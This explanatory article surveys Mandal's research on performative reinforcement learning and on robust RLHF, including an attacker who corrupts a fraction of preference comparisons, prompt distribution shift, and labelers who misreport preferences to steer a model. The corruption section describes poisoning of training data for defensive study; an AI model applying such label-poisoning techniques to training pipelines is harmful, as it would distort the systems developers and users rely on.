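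In one of their simulations, an action's reward equals the probability that the policy chooses it. Retraining starts with four equally likely actions. Each earns 1/4, so retraining leaves the policy unchanged, even though always choosing the same action would earn 1. Chen and Huang's method moved away from the starting policy and earned more.

Their guarantee also requires that the environment respond smoothly, that every policy visit every situation often enough, and that the regulariser be strong compared with the environment's response. The optimum they find is for the regularised objective, which in their case rewards randomness. The number of policies the method must evaluate to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Their simulation used about 800,000 evaluations, which would be very hard to carry out on real users.

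### Stability without a gradual response

Mandal's own later work addresses a different weakness, the assumption that a small change in the learner's policy causes only a small response. An opponent in a game, for example, may suddenly switch strategy after a tiny change. Gabriele Farina and Perdomo showed in 2026 that performative prediction doesn't need this assumption if the learner may pick at random from a mixture of models. In his sole-authored paper *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal asks whether mixtures of policies also remove the need for it in reinforcement learning.

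The answer depends on the kind of stability. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would earn more on average in the environments that the mixture's policies create. Local stability is weaker and roughly means that no small adjustment would help. Mandal proved that a simple learning rule reaches local stability in any environment, even one that responds abruptly. In each situation, the rule gradually favours actions that have earned more, and it gives more weight to situations that the policy visits often. The remaining gap to local stability falls as 1/√T after T rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

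Global stability can be impossible even with mixtures. Suppose a player must get through two pairs of doors, where either both left doors are safe or both right doors are, and the arrangement is always the one that is worse for the deployed policy. A player who chooses at random each time gets through both pairs with probability 1/4, and no policy can do better. Mixing two policies, one leaning very slightly left and the other very slightly right, can make each arrangement occur half the time. Changing the choice at one pair of doors then doesn't help on average, but always going left would get the player through half the time in those same environments. The mixture is therefore almost exactly locally stable but far from globally stable. Mandal used the AI model Fable 5 to generate the general version of this example.

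He also showed that approximate global stability is possible if the transitions stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed reference. They can change abruptly within that range, and the rewards can change in any way. The guaranteed gap then falls to about γε_P/(1 − γ)³. If γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.001, the gap is about 0.9, out of a maximum total reward of 10. Mandal proved that no algorithm with limited data can always get below a gap of order γε_P/(1 − γ), which is about a hundred times smaller in this example. How much of that difference a better method could remove is an open question.

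## How does his recent work protect learning from human feedback?

The learner can usually observe the rewards in Mandal's work on performative settings, but in RLHF it has only labelers' comparisons, which can mislead it. His three 2025 papers on this problem deal with comparisons changed by an attacker, prompts that differ from those used in training, and labelers who lie to get the system they want.

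### Corrupted comparisons

Mandal and colleagues presented the paper on corrupted data at the AISTATS conference in May 2025. They imagine an attacker who sees the whole dataset and can change up to a fraction ε of the records in any way, such as by reversing a labeler's choice or altering the description of the outputs being compared. Protection against this attacker also covers careless labelers, because their mistakes can do no more harm than the worst changes the attacker could make.

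The paper describes each output by a list of features, such as how polite or detailed a reply is. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights that the learner has to estimate. Ordinary RLHF chooses the weights that best explain all the comparisons. The robust method chooses both the weights and a fraction 1 − ε of the records, so that the weights explain the chosen records as well as possible. It alternates between keeping the records that the current weights explain best and fitting new weights to those records. Because the attacker may also have altered the features, the method first rescales them and filters out suspicious ones.

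Suppose 100 labelers compare a polite reply with a rude one, and the polite reply's reward is higher by 2. About 88 of them will prefer it. If an attacker reverses ten of those choices, the count becomes 78 to 22, and ordinary RLHF estimates a difference of only 1.27. Dropping the ten records that fit worst leaves 78 to 12 and an estimate of 1.87, much closer to the true value. But if there was no attack, the same procedure would drop the choices of ten honest people who preferred the rude reply, leaving 88 to 2 and an estimate of 3.78. The method can therefore make the estimate less accurate when the data is clean, and the developer has to choose ε in advance.

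Next, the method builds a confidence set of all the weights that fit the data almost as well as the estimate does. Mandal and colleagues make the set larger as ε grows, and collecting more data can't remove that part of the uncertainty. Finally, the method picks a policy that does well under the least favourable weights in the set. For example, if none of the compared replies contained a joke, the set will include weights under which labelers hate jokes, and the policy will tend to avoid jokes.

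The algorithm finds such a policy by repeatedly running a reinforcement learning method that tolerates corrupted data. After each run, it adjusts the weights to lower the best achievable reward, measured relative to a reference policy. It needs the reference because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.

How much harm the attacker can do depends on what the data covers. If all the compared replies are equally polite, the comparisons can't show how much labelers value politeness. Mandal and colleagues proved a bound on the loss of reward under each of three assumptions:

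| Assumption | What the data must cover | How the bound grows with ε | Effect of cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | Every way in which the features can vary | ε × e^√(log(1/ε)), or nearly ε | About 40 times smaller |
| Low relative condition number | The ways in which a good policy's outputs differ from others | ε^(1/4) | About 3 times smaller |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | A good policy's average features | √ε | 10 times smaller |

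The last column shows only how the bounds depend on ε. Under uniform coverage, the estimated weights are close enough to the true ones that the algorithm can skip the confidence set and run the reinforcement learning method once.

The ε^(1/4) rate is the weakest because the existing learning method returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, so the algorithm has to find the direction to move the weights by trying small random changes. The number of runs this takes grows as 1/ε³. For the last case, Mandal and colleagues designed a method that also returns the policy's average features, which give that direction directly. This improves the rate to √ε and needs only about 1/ε runs, but the formal result also requires the condition in the second row, so it isn't a strict improvement. That condition is enough for a √ε rate when a learner sees rewards directly, which suggests that a better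 RLHF method may exist.

The bounds also grow with the square or cube of the number of steps in a task, so they are more useful for short tasks than for long ones. The experiments are preliminary simulations in a large grid world. Mandal and colleagues do not settle how well the approach would work for language models, whose rewards are not a simple weighted sum of known features.

### Prompts unlike the training data

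Even when people compare answers honestly, the prompts may not match what users later ask. A developer might collect comparisons mostly from casual chat and then find that users want help with mathematics. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) train a model to do well on every mix of examples within a distance ρ of the training mix. The approach resembles Mandal's earlier fairness method, in which an adversary searched for the most damaging reweighting of the data.

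Developers usually train a model on small random batches of examples and give each example in a batch the same weight. The robust method moves a share ρ of the total weight from the examples the model performs best on to the one it performs worst on. In a batch of ten with ρ = 0.2, the two easiest examples lose all their weight and the hardest one's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The method then runs an ordinary training step with the new weights. If ρ = 1, the model learns only from the hardest example in each batch.

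For linear rewards, Mandal and colleagues proved that halving the error in the reward-training objective takes about four times as many steps, with batches about four times as large. The proof has to account for small batches giving a poor estimate of the worst mix.

They applied the reweighting to three kinds of training. One was the reward model, which scores replies. Another was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses those scores to train the language model. The last was DPO, which trains the language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. They used Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters (2B) and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model (7B). The reward models and DPO learned from 400,000 examples, and PPO from 5,000. RewardBench, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench are tests on data from outside the training set:

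| Training | Model | Test | Standard score (%) | Robust score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ρ = 0.2 | 2B | RewardBench | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| Reward model, ρ = 0.2 | 7B | RewardBench | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| PPO, ρ = 0.1 | 2B | HHH Alignment | 66.9 | 68.1 |
| PPO, ρ = 0.1 | 2B | MT-Bench | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| PPO, ρ = 0.1 | 7B | HHH Alignment | 42.1 | 57.4 |
| PPO, ρ = 0.1 | 7B | MT-Bench | 31.3 | 57.8 |
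| DPO, ρ = 0.4 | 2B | HHH Alignment | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| DPO, ρ = 0.4 | 2B | MT-Bench | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| DPO, ρ = 0.4 | 7B | HHH Alignment | 75.5 | 80.6 |
| DPO, ρ = 0.4 | 7B | MT-Bench | 67.7 | 72.1 |

The evidence is strongest for DPO, where three of the four scores rose by 3 to 5 points. The reward models barely changed on average. The 2B model's gain of 0.6 is about the size of the standard error, and the 7B model got slightly worse. The largest gains in the table were for PPO on the 7B model, but they are probably due more to a weak baseline, since standard PPO did far worse than standard DPO on the same tests.

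Mandal and colleagues emphasise reasoning, where the 2B reward model's score rose from 66.8 to 71.4 at ρ = 0.2, although its score on difficult chat examples fell from 45.0 to 42.5. They also report a gain of 23.4 points on a set of mathematics problems, but only in a single run at ρ = 0.4. Over five runs at that setting, the average reasoning score was 52.1, well below the standard model's. They say it isn't clear why robust training should help with reasoning in particular.

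Choosing ρ is also difficult. The 2B reward model did best at ρ = 0.2 and fell to an average of 46.4 at ρ = 1, while DPO often did best between 0.4 and 0.8. A developer who doesn't know how users' prompts will change has little basis for choosing a value.

The reweighting also conflicts with the protection against corrupted data, so a developer who faced both problems couldn't simply combine the two methods. A comparison that an attacker has reversed will often look like a hard example, so the reweighting would give it more influence, while the corruption method would discard it.

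### Labelers who want a different outcome

Some labelers may care what the finished system does. Someone labeling political answers, for instance, could label them dishonestly to push a chatbot towards their own views. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether an RLHF method can remove the reason to do this. Mandal wrote the NeurIPS paper with Thomas Kleine Buening, then at the Alan Turing Institute, and Jiarui Gan and Marta Kwiatkowska, then at Oxford.

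They assume that each labeler has their own feature weights and that the developer wants to maximise social welfare. One of their examples has two labelers and two actions. Suppose the actions are replies, and the two features are detail and humour. Labeler 1 cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 only about humour, (0, 1). Reply a has features (1/2, 1/2), and reply b has features (3/4, 0).

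| | Reply a | Reply b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2's true utility | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total from honest reports | 1 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 1's utility under the false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total when labeler 1 lies | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both labelers are honest, a method that maximises total reported utility picks reply a. But labeler 1 can answer the comparisons like someone who dislikes humour as much as they like detail. The method then picks reply b, which raises labeler 1's utility from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers average welfare from 1/2 to 3/8.

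One liar can do much more damage in a larger group. Suppose every labeler but one wants reply a, and the last gets a tiny benefit from reply b, which also rhymes. Nobody cares about rhymes, but by pretending to love them, the last labeler can get reply b chosen and reduce welfare almost to zero. The example depends on the others' preferences being so weak that together they are only about as strong as the preference one labeler can claim. Kleine Buening and colleagues also showed that labelers can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, a method that tries to make the least satisfied labeler as happy as possible.

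### Why honesty can be expensive

A developer could remove any incentive to lie by always following the same labeler, but the result might be bad for everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can do much better in the worst case. With k labelers, such a method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data.

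The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting from the 1970s. Under this theorem, if a voting rule doesn't use chance and at least three options can win, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, where the same voter's favourite always wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into an RLHF problem by making each option an action with its own feature. A voter's favourite gets a reward of 1, the second choice gets slightly less than 1, and the rest get almost nothing. A strategyproof RLHF method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either be a dictatorship or only ever choose between two fixed options, which might be worthless to everyone.

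Suppose ten friends are ordering one dish to share. Each has a different favourite that nobody else likes, and all of them like pizza almost as much as their favourite. Pizza gives a total utility of nearly 10, while a dictator would order their own favourite and give a total of about 1. Picking the dictator at random doesn't help, because every favourite gives the same total. Gibbard later proved that strategyproof rules that use chance can only mix dictatorships with choices between two fixed options.

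This is a worst-case result, so it is compatible with Mandal and Parkes's earlier finding that, in a large group, voters with similar tastes can rarely gain by lying.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by restricting the problem. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, computes a separate maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) for each labeler, meaning the weights that best explain that labeler's choices, and builds a confidence set around it. For each feature, it takes the median of the labelers' weights. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the confidence sets allow.

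Using the median limits how much a labeler can change the result by exaggerating. Suppose five labelers give humour weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The median is 1 and the average is 0.6, so both favour humour. If the first labeler claims a weight of −20, the average falls to −3 but the median is still 1.

A median alone isn't enough, because labelers could still exploit trade-offs between features. Labeler 1's lie worked because the only way to get more detail was to give up humour. The paper therefore assumes that the achievable feature averages form a hyperrectangle (a box with any number of dimensions), so a policy can set each feature anywhere within its range, whatever it does with the others. In the example, a policy could offer 3/4 detail and 1/2 humour at once, and labeler 1 would gain nothing by lying.

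Under this assumption, the algorithm raises each feature as far as it can if the median weight is positive and lowers it if the median is negative. In effect, labelers decide each feature by majority vote, and one who wants more humour can't get it by claiming to want less. The algorithm would be fully strategyproof with the exact reported weights, but it is only approximately so because it estimates them from a limited number of comparisons, and errors can change the sign of a median. With d features and n comparisons per labeler, the most a labeler can gain by lying is of order √(d/n), multiplied by a measure of how well that labeler's data covers every possible policy. Four times as many comparisons would halve the possible gain.

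So the algorithm avoids the 1/k limit mainly because the box assumption rules out cases like the ten friends', where an order of one dish can't include all ten favourites. The assumption is also hard to satisfy in practice, since a reply can't be both as short and as detailed as possible.

The bound on lost welfare has two parts. Ignoring logarithms and constants, it is

√(d/k) + k√(d/n) × (how poorly the data covers the best policy).

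The first part comes from using the median instead of the average, and the second from estimating the weights. Going from 10 labelers to 40 halves the first part but quadruples the second, unless each labeler answers 16 times as many comparisons.

The first part also needs a stronger assumption than the preprint states. Its proof assumes that the median and the average approach the same value as the number of labelers grows. That is true if tastes are spread symmetrically, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose 60% of labelers give humour a weight of 1 and 40% give it a weight of −4. However many labelers there are, the median is 1 and the average is −1, so the algorithm will add humour that lowers welfare.

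The preprint has no experiments. Its guarantees cover single decisions and tasks with several steps, but only for rewards that are linear in known features. Kleine Buening and colleagues list non-linear rewards and more restricted sets of policies as future work.

Other researchers have tried to use payments to make labelers honest. Some extend the idea behind the second-price auction, charging people for how their reports affect others. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many applications, but their method gives labelers no reason to make an effort if they don't care about the outcome. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, include effort in their model. They propose a mechanism based on agreement between peers, as in Mandal's work on peer prediction, but had not yet proved that it has the properties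 they want.

### What he has said about alignment

Mandal lists alignment among his research directions on his Warwick profile and says he often uses tools from computational social choice, game theory and machine learning theory.

His joint papers are more specific about what alignment requires. In the paper on changed prompts, Mandal and colleagues write that truly aligning language models with human intentions requires models that generalise to unseen tasks. They also want robust methods to change existing training software as little as possible, so that developers can adopt them easily. The strategyproof paper treats alignment as maximising the labelers' average utility and assumes the labelers represent the population the system should serve. These statements are about research goals and don't cover how dangerous advanced AI is or how governments should regulate it.
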